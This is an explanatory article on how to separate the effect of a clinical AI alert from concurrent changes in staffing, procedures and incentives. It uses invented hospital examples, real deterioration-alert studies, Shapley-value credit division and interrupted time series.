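# Separating the effect of an AI system from the effect of the human process around it

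## What changes when an AI system is put to use

An organisation that starts using an artificial intelligence (AI) system usually also rewrites procedures, moves or retrains staff and sets new targets. Any of these changes can raise or lower harm independently of the AI. Separating the effect of the AI from the effect of the human process around it is therefore a problem of causal inference, the part of statistics concerned with what would have happened under other conditions. The problem arises wherever people act on a machine's output, including in hospitals, police forces and armies. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) argues that AI in use reshapes an organisation's processes and incentives, while the usual evaluation methods still focus on the model's capabilities.

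A hypothetical hospital ward has 2,000 admissions a year. In January it introduces a deterioration alert. Every hour, a model uses each patient's vital signs and blood tests to estimate the chance that the patient will soon die or need intensive care, and the system pages staff if the estimate passes a threshold. In the same month, the hospital hires a response nurse who has no patients of her own and walks the ward looking for people in trouble. It also trains all staff on deterioration and sets a target for someone to reach the bedside within 15 minutes of a page. Deaths on the ward fall from 60 in the year before these changes to 48 in the year after, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the fall, if any, was due to the model.

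The two totals cannot settle the question, because they reflect the whole *deployment package*, which is everything that changes when an AI system goes into use. Here the package consists of the model, the threshold, the wording of the page, the nurse, the course and the target. The *surrounding process* is everything in the package except the model: who sees the output, what they must do, how many they are and what their employer rewards. Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of nursing research. They write that a hospital introduces a "model-plus-workflow package", which includes the way staff receive the output and the actions it triggers.

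### From the model's output to the patient

Several steps lie between the model and a prevented death. The model produces an output, the system displays an alert, a person interprets it, somebody acts, and the patient does better or worse. Health informatics calls such a sequence the information value chain. *The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records* describes it as a simple causal model in which each step depends on the one before, and the chance of getting from one step to the next varies with the setting.

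People's decisions affect even which alerts an AI system produces. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto began using a deterioration alert called CHARTwatch on its general medical ward in 2020. Its clinicians recommended a ratio of two false alerts to each true one, and the developers set the alert threshold to match, as Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues report in *From compute to care* (2022). With a lower threshold, the same model would have identified more deteriorating patients, but the extra false alerts would have worn out more nurses.

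CHARTwatch sends its alerts by paging the doctors' team phones and the charge nurse, who runs the shift. It doesn't send another page about the same patient for 48 hours. It also supplies information for a twice-daily email that charge nurses use to assign more experienced nurses to higher-risk patients. This staffing procedure can change who looks after a patient before anyone has answered a page.

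The person who reads the alert must decide whether to believe it. That decision depends partly on training and partly on *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence should have led to a different decision. On the invented ward, automation bias could lead a nurse to walk past a grey, sweating patient because no page has come, or a doctor to send a plainly well patient to intensive care because of a page. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* calls these errors of omission and commission. A review from October 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the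 very experienced. The experimenters had staged the suggestions and made 12 of the last 40 wrong, so the figures do not carry over to a working clinic, but wrong suggestions probably reduce accuracy there too.

Incentives also affect which patient a nurse sees first. A nurse with a 15-minute target for answering pages will go to the paged patient first, even if she is more worried about the patient in the next bed.

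Staff then have to act on the model's output, and they may get better at this while the model stays the same. At St. Michael's, the share of alerts followed by the prescribed checks of vital signs rose from an average of 65% in the first months to 74% about a year later. The model's accuracy in live use was close to its accuracy during *silent running*, when the hospital recorded its output on live cases without showing it to staff. The usual measure of accuracy is the AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates above a randomly chosen one who does not. It was 0.79 in silent running and 0.76 in use. Sometimes an alert gives staff nothing new to do. *Clinical problem selection for machine learning-based clinical decision support* (Vinnakota, Hodgman and Ehrmann, 2026) describes a hypothetical alert in intensive care predicting that a patient will need a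 breathing tube within 48 hours. The patient looks well, nurses already check on him hourly, and more support is not yet justified, so even a near-perfect prediction would not change his care.

A changed action does not guarantee a better outcome either. Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *The early warning paradox*, cite two randomised trials of pop-up alerts for acute kidney injury in which doctors changed what they did but patients did not fare better. At the non-teaching hospitals in one of the trials, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% in the other group.

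The process can also change which deaths the hospital counts. CHARTwatch sends the palliative care team a daily list of newly high-risk patients, and the hospital's later study counted only non-palliative deaths. If the list led more dying patients to receive palliative care, the count would fall even if no lives were saved. Palliative care may be good for those patients, but an evaluator has to check for this shift before concluding that more patients survived.

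Suppose that 100 patients in the invented ward deteriorate during the year and the model scores 60 of them above the threshold. Staff who are free to respond receive pages about 54 of them. They visit 45, change the treatment of 30, and 6 live who would have died under the old practice. If a better model caught 66 patients and the later steps kept the same success rates, the number of lives saved would rise from 6 to 6.6. With the original model, persuading staff to visit all 54 patients would raise it to 7.2, if the extra visits did as much good as the others.

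The model and the response nurse together saved 8 patients. The model flagged 6 of them, but the nurse would have found 4 of those 6 on her rounds without a page, and she saved the other 2 without an alert. The process without the model would therefore have saved 6 patients, so the model added 2.

### What would have happened otherwise

Statements like these depend on a *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened to the same people if one stated thing had been different. A *potential outcome* is the outcome a person would have under a given condition, whether or not that condition occurred. A patient admitted in March has one potential outcome under the old practice, another under the new process with no alert, and another under the full package. The hospital observes only one of them. The *comparator* is the condition an evaluator compares the deployment with, and the effect depends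 on which comparator is used, as the ward's second year shows.

| Condition in the second year | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Old practice | 56 |
| New process, no alert | 50 |
| New process, alert from a simple rule on vital signs | 49 |
| Full package with the model | 48 |

Only the 48 is on record. An author can invent the other three; a real hospital has to estimate them.

The old practice would have produced 56 deaths and not 60, because a hospice opened nearby that January and took in four people who would otherwise have died on the ward. The hospice is a *concurrent change*, a change in procedure, staffing, incentives, caseload or record-keeping that happens around the time the AI arrives. The response nurse is a concurrent change too, but she belongs to the package and the hospice does not. Of the 12 fewer deaths, then, 4 have nothing to do with the deployment, 6 would have come from the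 new process alone, and 2 came from adding the model to it. (Without the nurse the model might have added more than 2, or nothing, a dependence that statisticians call interaction.)

The concurrent change at St. Michael's was larger, because the pandemic began between the old regime and the new. Non-palliative deaths on the ward fell from 2.1% of patients to 1.6%, an adjusted relative risk of 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.00). They also fell on other wards that did not use CHARTwatch, from 2.1% to 1.9%. The SGEM (2024), a podcast that appraises medical studies, accepted the reported association but listed other possible explanations for so small a difference: unmeasured differences between the patients, staff behaving differently when observed, and the disruption of the pandemic. The headline of Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized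 patients* (2024) attributes the whole 26% reduction to the AI tool. Lower on the page, one of the study's authors says, more exactly, that it evaluated the deployment of "the entire AI solution".

*Confounding* is a distortion in a comparison caused by something that influences both who gets the AI and the outcome. If the invented hospital had first switched on the alert in the bays with the most senior nurses, those bays would have had fewer deaths even without the software. The same problem arises in *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, a ward study from January 2026. Of 2,906 patients who triggered an alert, staff reassessed or treated 1,409 within 24 hours, and the researchers compared these with the rest, whom they labelled usual care. In the first group, 1.06% of patients had a cardiac arrest, compared with 2.07% in the second.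 But staff chose whom to reassess, and they may have passed over patients for reasons that also affected the risk of arrest. The researchers adjusted for the differences they had measured, but could not adjust for those they had not. The study also had no patients who went without the AI, since everyone in both groups had triggered an alert, so at best it measures the effect of acting on an alert.

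### Three questions and the decisions they serve

People who ask whether an AI system "works" usually run three questions together.

The effect of the whole package on the ward is the gap between 56 deaths and 48, or 0.4 percentage points of all admissions. A hospital deciding whether to keep the deployment needs this figure, and can make that decision without knowing which component produced the benefit. A study at Stanford Hospital comes close to measuring such an effect. A score of 65 out of 100 triggered an alert that called the nurse and the physician to a structured huddle with a checklist. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) compared patients whose highest score fell just above 65 with patients just below it. The combined rate of emergency team calls, transfers to intensive care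 and cardiac arrests was 10.4 percentage points lower above the threshold (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1), with no clear difference in deaths. The paper describes this as the effect of an "intervention package" and not of the score in isolation. Strictly, it is the effect of the alert and the huddle, because anything the staff had learned and applied to every patient would have helped people on both sides of the threshold.

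*What did the model add, given the process?* Compared with the new process without the alert, the model prevented 2 deaths on the ward, or 0.1 percentage points. This figure is useful for deciding whether to replace the model or fix the process. A manager who credits the model with preventing all 12 deaths might install the alert on a second ward and save money by leaving out the nurse. The simple rule also matters to this decision, because the model prevents only one more death a year than the rule does, and a hospital could reasonably ask whether that justifies the licence fee. Many hospitals already use such rules, called early warning scores, which are computed from vital signs. It isn't certain that those save lives either. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, an overview of reviews from August 2026, found the evidence on deaths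 mixed and largely non-randomised.

*What caused one particular event?* Suppose a woman dies on the ward one night in April. The model had scored her just below the threshold, and the response nurse was at the far end of the corridor, answering a page to meet her 15-minute target. The woman may have died because the model didn't flag her or because the target drew the nurse away, or she may have died regardless. The hospital has to ask which if it wants to assign responsibility or prevent a repeat. It can't find out from the average effect, because a net eight lives saved could mean that ten were saved and two were lost, possibly including hers.

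*Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) treats this last kind of question as logically different from the others. Asking what an intervention will do requires forecasting the outcome with it and without it, and good data can in principle supply both forecasts. Asking whether it caused an outcome that has already happened is different because the events are already known. We know that the woman had a low score and that she died, but not whether the low score led to her death, and data can often only put bounds on the probability that it did. Courts make a similar distinction. When more than three thousand women sued Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes, they had to show both that the drug can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. The court held that the first point was arguable only at the highest dose, and that the women in the two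 test cases could not establish the second.

### Why accuracy on stored data is not enough

Developers typically test a model on stored records held back from training and report an AUC or a similar metric. We can't answer any of the three questions from that number, because the records describe patients under the old practice, when nobody acted on the model's output. The ward's model would have the same AUC on those records whether or not the hospital hired a response nurse, but the number of deaths would differ. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an intervention*, call such metrics "disconnected from the effect of intervening with the AI model", and *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) describes evaluating a deployed model as a different task, closer to causal inference.

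A model's accuracy can rise even as its use harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a cancer centre that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, because they have the better outlook. Fast-growing tumours, however, respond better to radiation. Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and that when everyone is treated, 70 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survive six months. Without treatment, the slow group would still have 70 survivors, but the fast group would have only 20. Once the centre adopts the model, 20 more patients die within six months, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the patients with the poor forecast now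 do even worse. The paper proves that such cases form a substantial class, even in a simple setting with one yes-or-no patient characteristic.

An alert that saves lives can look inaccurate because treatment prevents the deaths it predicted. Logan Ellis and colleagues used records from King's College Hospital in London to test how well two single measurements predicted death within 24 hours. Age did fairly well, but haemoglobin, which drops when a patient bleeds, did no better than chance. Ellis and colleagues' explanation is that doctors treat bleeding and so prevent the deaths that low haemoglobin would have predicted.

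A good AUC still matters, because staff can hardly act well on a score that ranks patients at random. But it measures only the first step of the chain, and the later steps can succeed or fail. It is even less useful for understanding the death of the woman in April. Any model with an AUC of 0.79 will miss some patients, and we can't tell from that figure whether a page would have brought someone to her bed in time, or whether they could still have helped her.

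## When the AI's contribution depends on the process around it

On the invented ward, the model saved two lives with a process that included a roaming nurse and a 15-minute target. With a different process, the same model could have saved more patients, or none. A second invented hospital shows how much the model's effect can vary. The hospital is considering a deterioration model and a response team, made up of a doctor and a nurse whose only job is to treat patients who are getting worse. Let *m* be 1 if the hospital uses the model and 0 if not, let *p* be 1 if it has the team and 0 if not, and let Y(*m*, *p*) be the number of deaths per 1,000 patients.

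| | No response team (*p* = 0) | Response team (*p* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No model (*m* = 0) | 50 | 45 |
| Model (*m* = 1) | 48 | 36 |

A real hospital could estimate all four cells with a trial that assigns wards to the four conditions at random.

Together, the model and the team reduce deaths from 50 to 36, saving 14 lives. The model alone saves only 2, because its pages go to doctors who are busy elsewhere. The team alone saves 5, reducing deaths to 45, because it has to find its patients by walking round. Adding the model once the hospital has the team saves another 45 − 36 = 9 lives, because a page now brings someone to the bed within minutes.

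The *interaction* is the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects. Here it is 14 − (2 + 5) = 7 lives saved. Equivalently, the team raises the model's effect by 7, from 2 to 9, and the model raises the team's effect by 7, from 5 to 12. If neither component harms anyone, at least 7 of the 14 patients survive only because the hospital has both, since the model alone and the team alone could have saved at most 7 between them.

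An interaction can also be negative. The nurse on the first ward would have found four of the six patients whom the model flagged and the package saved, even without the model, so her contribution and the model's overlapped for those four.

Whether there is an interaction can depend on the unit. If the hospital with both components had 43.2 deaths instead of 36, the model would cut deaths by 4% with or without the team, so there would be no interaction in percentages. There would be a small one in lives, because the model would save 1.8 lives with the team (4% of 45) and 2 without it (4% of 50). The choice of unit matters more when a total is a product, such as civilian casualties, which equal the number of strikes times the casualties per strike.

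### Dividing the credit

The table doesn't determine what share of the 14 lives saved belongs to the AI. If we credit each step with the fall in deaths that follows it, the AI's share depends on the order of the steps. If the hospital introduces the model first and the team second, the model gets 2 lives, or 14%. If the team comes first, the model gets 9, or 64%. The credits add up to 14 either way. Crediting each component with the lives that would be lost by removing it doesn't help, because the model would get 9 and the team 12, for a total of 21, which is more than the package saved. More data wouldn't settle the matter, because these methods use the same four cells and differ in how they define "share".

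Banks have the same difficulty when they rerun a loss forecast with several new inputs and want to know which one changed the result. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) notes that when inputs interact, the amount credited to each one generally varies with the order in which the analyst switches them. Its remedy is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game. The method calculates what each component adds in every possible order and takes the average. The model adds 2 if it comes first and 9 if it comes second, so it gets 5.5. The team adds 5 if it comes first and 12 if it comes second, so it gets 8.5.

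The averaging has a better justification than splitting the difference. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021), which uses the method to explain changes in data, lists four fairness conditions that only the Shapley value satisfies:

- *Efficiency*: the credits add up to the total.
- *Symmetry*: components that contribute the same amount to every combination of the others get equal credit.
- *Null player*: a component that contributes nothing to any combination gets nothing.
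- *Additivity*: the credit for two sets of results added together is the sum of the credits for each set.

We can derive the hospital's split from these conditions by dividing the 14 lives into three parts. The model saves 2 with or without the team, so the team contributes nothing to that part and the model gets all of it. In the same way, the team gets 5. The remaining 7 lives are saved only when both are present. Neither contributes more than the other to that part, so each gets 3.5. In total, the model gets 5.5 and the team gets 8.5.

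A hospital could reasonably use this split to divide a bonus between the software supplier and the team. But no decision the hospital makes about the model will change the number of deaths by 5.5. Buying the model without the team prevents 2 deaths, and switching it off when the hospital has both leads to 9 more. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's expected marginal worth "to a coalition formed at random", but hospitals don't choose their staff at random. The 5.5 would be a correct forecast only as an average over many such hospitals, exactly half of which had the team.

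The split also depends on how many components we divide the package into. Suppose the doctor and the nurse achieve nothing unless both are on duty, and the accountant now lists them as two components. The model adds 9 lives when it comes after both of them, which happens in two of the six possible orders, and 2 lives in the other four. Its credit falls from 5.5 to 4.3, although nothing has changed on the wards. Listing more components also requires more evidence, because each one doubles the number of conditions. The first ward's package had six components, from the model to the 15-minute target, so it would need a table of 64 cells.

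*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) makes a related objection to using the method to explain how much each input mattered to a model's prediction. It argues that the method solves a game-theoretic problem that doesn't match the uses people propose for the answer. The same mismatch arises here if a manager reads the 5.5 as the number of lives the hospital would lose without the model.

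### Bricks and mortar

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, reprinted from 1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that it is a mistake to try to say how much of a human trait is due to genes and how much to environment. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, he wrote, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one man lays all the bricks and the other makes the mortar, it would be absurd to measure their contributions by comparing the volumes of brick and mortar. When causes interact in producing an event, "it becomes conceptually impossible to assign quantitative values" to them. Similarly, at least seven of the hospital's survivors needed both the page and someone free to answer it, so it makes no sense to credit the model with half of each survival.

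Statisticians had tried to avoid the problem by instead asking what proportion of the differences between people goes with differences in their genes. Lewontin objected that the answer depends on which genes and environments are common in the population. Comparisons between hospitals have the same problem. Suppose a regulator compares hospitals with and without the model, and every hospital has the death rates in the table. If 90% of the hospitals in each group have a response team, the model will appear to save 8.3 lives per 1,000 patients. If 10% have one, it will appear to save 2.7. And if every hospital has a team, staffing will explain none of the differences between them, even though 12 more patients per 1,000 would die wherever the model is in use if the teams were disbanded. Lewontin made the same point about inherited metabolic diseases, where a simple change in the environment can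 completely alter a trait that is entirely heritable in a population today.

He proposed studying what geneticists call the norm of reaction, a table showing what each genotype produces in each environment. The hospital's four cells form a small version of such a table. A fuller table might show that no model is best everywhere. A sensitive model that sends many pages could save the most lives in a hospital with a large team, but do worse than one that sends fewer in a hospital with two exhausted doctors.

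Lewontin allowed that shares make sense in one case, when effects simply add, so that each cause has the same effect regardless of the other. If the hospital with both components had had 43 deaths, the model would have saved 2 lives and the team 5, whichever was added first. But he warned against assuming additivity because it is simple, or because one population shows little interaction, since a narrow range of environments can hide it. A trial in five well-staffed teaching hospitals could miss an interaction between the model and the team for the same reason.

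Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, rejects the comparison of causes only in part. He accepts that it makes no sense to credit genes or environment in a single case, but thinks that one of them may well be responsible for more of the variation across a population. He too considers the analysis of variance a poor tool for measuring this.

### Evidence from emergency calls and police departments

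Economists call two things complements when having one raises the return on the other. In the hospital's table, this corresponds to a positive interaction. Many economists have suspected that computers bring benefits only where employers also reorganise the work.

Athey and Stern (2002), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Emergency Health Care Outcomes*, tested this on ambulance calls in Pennsylvania, where almost half of the 67 counties changed their emergency call technology between 1994 and 1996. The technology was Enhanced 911 (E911), which shows the call-taker the caller's address. Some counties also adopted Emergency Medical Dispatching, a job design in which call-takers ask medical questions, give instructions by phone and prioritize calls. There was good reason to expect the two to be complements. Athey and Stern (2000), in *The Adoption and Impact of Advanced Emergency Response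 Services*, had pointed out that a call-taker who doesn't need to ask for the address has more time to find out how ill the patient is and to explain what to do until the ambulance comes.

The working-paper version of the later study estimated that E911 raised the short-term survival of cardiac patients by about 1%, from 96.2%. Accounting for the new job design did not change that result, and there was no significant interaction between E911 and the job design, which were "neither substitutes nor complements". The study is a good example of separating the effect of a technology from the effect of a way of working, but it doesn't support the idea that technology needs matching work practices. It also doesn't show that the interaction was zero. An interaction is a difference between two differences, and a study with equal numbers of patients in each of the four combinations of technology and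 job design needs about four times as many patients to detect one as to detect an average effect of the same size.

Even the technology in this study came with other changes. Before a county could use E911, it had to give every home a unique street address and map them all, and adopting 911 services usually brought some centralisation of call-taking. The estimated effect of E911 probably includes some of the benefit of better addresses, which a call centre without E911 could also have used.

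Police records fit the economists' suspicion better. Garicano and Heaton (2007), in *Information Technology, Organization, and Productivity in the Public Sector*, followed American police departments from 1987 to 2003 and found that computers by themselves were not associated with less crime or a higher clearance rate (the share of crimes solved). They then looked for departments that ran something like Compstat, the New York system of mapping crime and holding commanders to account for it. They defined such a system by five elements: computerised crime analysis, problem-solving methods, feedback on results, deployment by district and better-educated officers. Departments with all five had clearance rates 2.2 percentage points higher, compared with an average rate of 22%. Each element on its own made almost no difference.

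Garicano and Heaton call this evidence "only suggestive". They had to compare different departments because the survey answers were too inconsistent to track changes within each one. A department that adopts all five practices may simply have better managers. *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design*, by Athey and Stern, analyses this kind of bias. The bias can make several different tests for complements err in the same direction, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the practices are complements. To avoid it, a researcher needs something that makes organisations more likely to adopt a practice but is unrelated to the unobserved benefits they would get from it.

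Other findings are mixed. *Organizational Redesign Information Technologies and Workplace Productivity* used a large national sample of workplaces over time and found no evidence that combining computers with reorganisation had much effect on productivity. Ennen and Richter reviewed the literature and concluded that different kinds of resources reinforce each other when skilfully matched, but that the evidence for individual management practices is inconsistent. These findings don't justify assuming that the interaction between an AI system and the process around it is large, or that there is none.

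### Should we judge the model or the whole package?

If a model can save 2 lives or 9 depending on the staff, one response is to stop judging models separately from the process around them. McCradden, Joshi and colleagues (2023) take this position in *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare*. Their central idea is the "intervention ensemble", which one of them, the philosopher Alex London, had earlier helped to develop in work on drug trials. A drug helps only at the right dose, on the right schedule and in the right patients. The ensemble is the drug together with all of these, and a trial tests the whole ensemble. For an AI system, McCradden and colleagues list six elements: the use case, the task and its intended outcome, the standard of performance, performance in different groups of patients, the conditions and limits of use, and monitoring.

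They apply the list to IDx-DR, an approved system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. In its main trial, it detected 87% of the patients with disease and cleared 90% of those without. These figures depended on the trial's conditions as well as the software. The ten primary care clinics used a standard camera, and the operators were non-specialists with four hours of training. The same software might do worse in a clinic with a different camera and no training. No one had directly tested whether the screening reduced eye problems.

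In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar view by considering deliberate misuse. A phishing email looks like an ordinary email, and the harm is in the page it links to, which is never shown to the model. A model could therefore refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Safety depends largely on where and how people use the model, and the best defences, such as email scanners, are outside it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the argument applies less strongly to accidents, that models should refuse some content whatever the context, and that testing and aligning models is still worthwhile.

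One reason to measure components separately is that different people control them. Usually only the developer can retrain the model, while the hospital using it hires the nurses. A regulator may be able to take the model off the market without having any say over night shifts. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

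Judging only the whole package can also lead to bad decisions. A hospital that reads about the 14 lives and buys the model will save only 2 if it has no team. If a package saves nobody, the model may be useless, or it may be good but a badly chosen target has cancelled out its benefit. An evaluator who looks only at the total would scrap the package in either case. Measuring components in isolation can mislead too. A hospital that tries the model for a year before paying for a team will save 2 lives per 1,000 and may well cancel the licence, without finding out that the model and team together would have saved 14.

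### The model's effect given a stated process

Much of this disagreement goes away if evaluators report the *conditional effect*, which is the model's effect given a stated process, or Y(0, *p*) − Y(1, *p*) with the same *p* in both terms. For the second hospital, it is 2 without the team and 9 with it. A developer or buyer can act on this number because it isolates the model's effect. Evaluators must also describe the process for the number to have meaning, as the defenders of the ensemble want them to.

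Both sides already use something close to it. McCradden and colleagues take the example of drug researchers, who vary the dose to find the right one before a trial tests the ensemble. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend assessing *marginal risk*, the risk that releasing a model adds to that from existing models and other technology, given the defences already in place. Such an assessment goes out of date when the models or defences change.

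A developer could publish the effect for several processes, and each hospital could look for the one most like its own. The developer would have to describe who receives the alert, how many people can respond, and what other work they have. A hospital with a team for half the week would still have to guess the effect, since nobody has tested that process, and it might not be halfway between 2 and 9. The patient mix may also matter. *Health Information Technology and Patient Outcomes*, a study of Medicare admissions from 2002 to 2007, found that the effect of hospital computer systems on deaths depended on the type of patient.

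The process is also hard to keep the same, because introducing the model can change it. For example, nurses might make fewer rounds because they trust the alert. An evaluator can hold the written procedure and staffing fixed and count the missed rounds as part of the model's effect. Or she can require the same number of rounds in both conditions, but that answers a different question and may make the model look better.

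Conditional effects can't be used to divide credit or blame, because the 9 lives that depend on the model overlap with the 12 that depend on the team. A hospital and a supplier that want to split a payment will still need a convention such as the Shapley value.

Sometimes one cell of the table doesn't describe a possible hospital. At Stanford, the alert itself called the nurse and the physician to their huddle, so to define "the huddle without the alert", an evaluator has to choose something else that would call them together, such as a simple rule on vital signs. The model's conditional effect would then be the number of lives it saves beyond those saved by the rule, which could be small even if the huddles save many.

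## Comparing outcomes over time and across sites without a trial

Few hospitals run the trial that would fill in the four cells of such a table. Most switch the system on and then have their own records from before and after, and perhaps those of a ward or hospital that doesn't use it. An evaluator can still learn a good deal from these records if she knows which other changes each comparison controls for and which it doesn't.

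### Before and after

A third invented hospital has 2,000 admissions a year on its medical ward. In the five years before the hospital bought a deterioration alert, the ward had 66, 64, 62, 60 and 70 deaths. In the first year with the alert, the ward had 50. A simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that the alert saved 20 lives (70 minus 50).

But deaths had been falling by two a year until the bad year. On that trend, the ward could expect 58 deaths in the last year before the alert and 56 in the first year with it, so 2 of the 20 lives would have been saved anyway.

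The 70 deaths were also partly bad luck. When a ward expects 58 deaths, chance alone will produce 70 or more in about one year in fifteen, and the next year will probably be closer to normal whatever the hospital does. This is called regression to the mean, and it particularly affects evaluations of new systems because a board is most likely to buy one after a bad year. Here it explains 12 of the 20 lives, the difference between 70 and 58.

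The remaining 6 lives can't all be credited to the alert either, because they also reflect everything else that was new that year, such as a mild flu season or an extra nurse. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several threats of this kind, including other interventions during the study, people who improve with practice whether or not they have the AI, and a software update that changes the interface halfway through.

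An AI system can also change what the hospital records. Suppose doctors used to diagnose acute kidney injury in 100 patients a year, of whom 20 died. A new alert finds 50 more cases, all milder. Two of these patients die, as they would have without the diagnosis. The death rate among diagnosed patients falls from 20% to 14.7% (22 out of 150), although the alert has saved nobody. An evaluator who counted diagnoses would wrongly conclude that kidney injury had become 50% more common since the AI arrived. Counting all deaths on the ward avoids both mistakes.

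Sometimes the definition of an outcome changes for reasons unrelated to the AI. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* gives the example of sepsis, which international guidelines redefined in 2016 in terms of organ dysfunction. A study that ran across that date would have counted two different conditions under one name. In other fields, nobody can record the outcome of interest. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that true criminal behaviour is unobservable, so evaluators use arrests instead, which also depend on what the police do.

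### When a useful alert looks inaccurate

These errors mostly flatter the AI. An evaluator who checks the alerts instead of the deaths can make the opposite error.

Suppose a model flags 200 patients on a ward, 100 of whom would deteriorate under the old practice. While the alerts are hidden from staff, 50% of them are correct. The hospital then shows the alerts to staff, who prevent 60 of the 100 patients from deteriorating. Only 40 of the 200 flagged patients now deteriorate, so the measured share of correct alerts falls to 20%, even though the model is as good at picking out patients as it was before. If staff had prevented 90 from deteriorating, the share would have fallen to 5%.

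In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) demonstrated this with a published hospital model. They simulated clinicians treating some of the patients the model flagged, and deleted the bad outcomes that treatment would have prevented. The more often the simulated clinicians acted, and the better their treatment worked, the less accurate the model appeared. A hospital that trusted these figures might abandon a good model, or retrain it on the new records, in which the warning signs of deterioration look fairly harmless because staff responded to them. Girish Nadkarni of Mount Sinai, quoted in University of Michigan IHPI's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, warns that indiscriminate updates will cause false alarms and unnecessary testing.

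When staff left flagged patients untreated, it was probably because the patients looked well, so studying only that group doesn't solve the problem. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) describes this as a choice between two biases. Using all patients introduces outcome bias, because treatment has altered the results, and using only untreated patients may introduce selection bias.

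*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) examines how this affects routine monitoring. Its example is a model that predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. Clinicians who trust the model book early follow-up appointments for patients it rates as high-risk. If the appointments work, some of these patients avoid a return, so the model's high-risk predictions look less accurate than they are. Its low-risk predictions look more accurate than they are, because patients without an appointment tend to be at low risk already.

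Feng and colleagues simulated a sudden change in patients' risks that made the model out of date, and measured how long each monitoring method took to raise an alarm. The naive method, which used the observed outcomes without adjustment, was the fastest when the change affected every patient, but only because the share of correct warnings had already dropped when the model went into use. In other settings it could be one of the slowest.

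One repair is to give more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual. If patients of a certain kind have a one-in-five chance of going without an appointment, each one who goes without counts as five. This works only if every kind of patient sometimes goes without, and if the records contain every reason for the clinicians' choices that also affects the outcome. Feng and colleagues note that a more accurate model makes the first condition more likely to fail. The hospital could guarantee both conditions by assigning appointments at random with known probabilities, but in the simulations this led to faster detection only in some settings. The most powerful method checked whether the model's predictions were too extreme within particular groups of patients. It doesn't need the weights, but it can raise an alarm over a small group for whom the model was never accurate.

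Ansari and colleagues instead correct the measured share directly:

true share of correct alerts = measured share − (model's effect on the rate of deterioration ÷ share of patients flagged)

In the example, the model lowers the rate of deterioration by 60 in 2,000, so its effect is −0.03. It flags 10% of patients, so the true share is 0.20 + 0.03 ÷ 0.10 = 0.50, the same as in silent running.

To use the formula, the hospital must estimate the −0.03, which it can do from the change in treatment. Suppose treatment cuts a patient's chance of deteriorating by 40 percentage points, and staff treated 50 patients a year before the alert and 200 after. The 150 extra treatments prevent 60 deteriorations, which is 3% of 2,000. The 40-point figure must come from a study free of confounding, and nobody can verify that from the data. The correction would also fail if a better drug were introduced in the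 same month and the hospital kept using the old figure. If a new blood test also led staff to treat more patients, the effect in the formula would be that of the alert and the test together. The method could still recover the model's accuracy, and so show that the model hasn't decayed, but it couldn't show how many lives the model saves.

### Projecting the old trend

Several designs improve on the simple before-and-after comparison. An *interrupted time series* extends the earlier trend to estimate what would have happened without the change. In its simplest form, the analyst fits

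deaths in year *t* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × *A*

where *A* is 0 before the alert and 1 afterwards. The slope *b* captures the existing trend, and *c* is the jump when the alert arrives. Analysts often add a term that lets the slope change as well.

The third hospital's figures show how much one bad year can change the estimate. A line fitted to the first four years predicts 56 deaths for the year of the alert, so the estimated effect is 6 lives saved. Including the bad year changes the line's slope from a fall of 2 deaths a year to a rise of 0.4. The line then predicts about 66 deaths, and the estimated effect grows to nearly 16 lives saved. The bad year would have less influence if the line were fitted to more earlier years.

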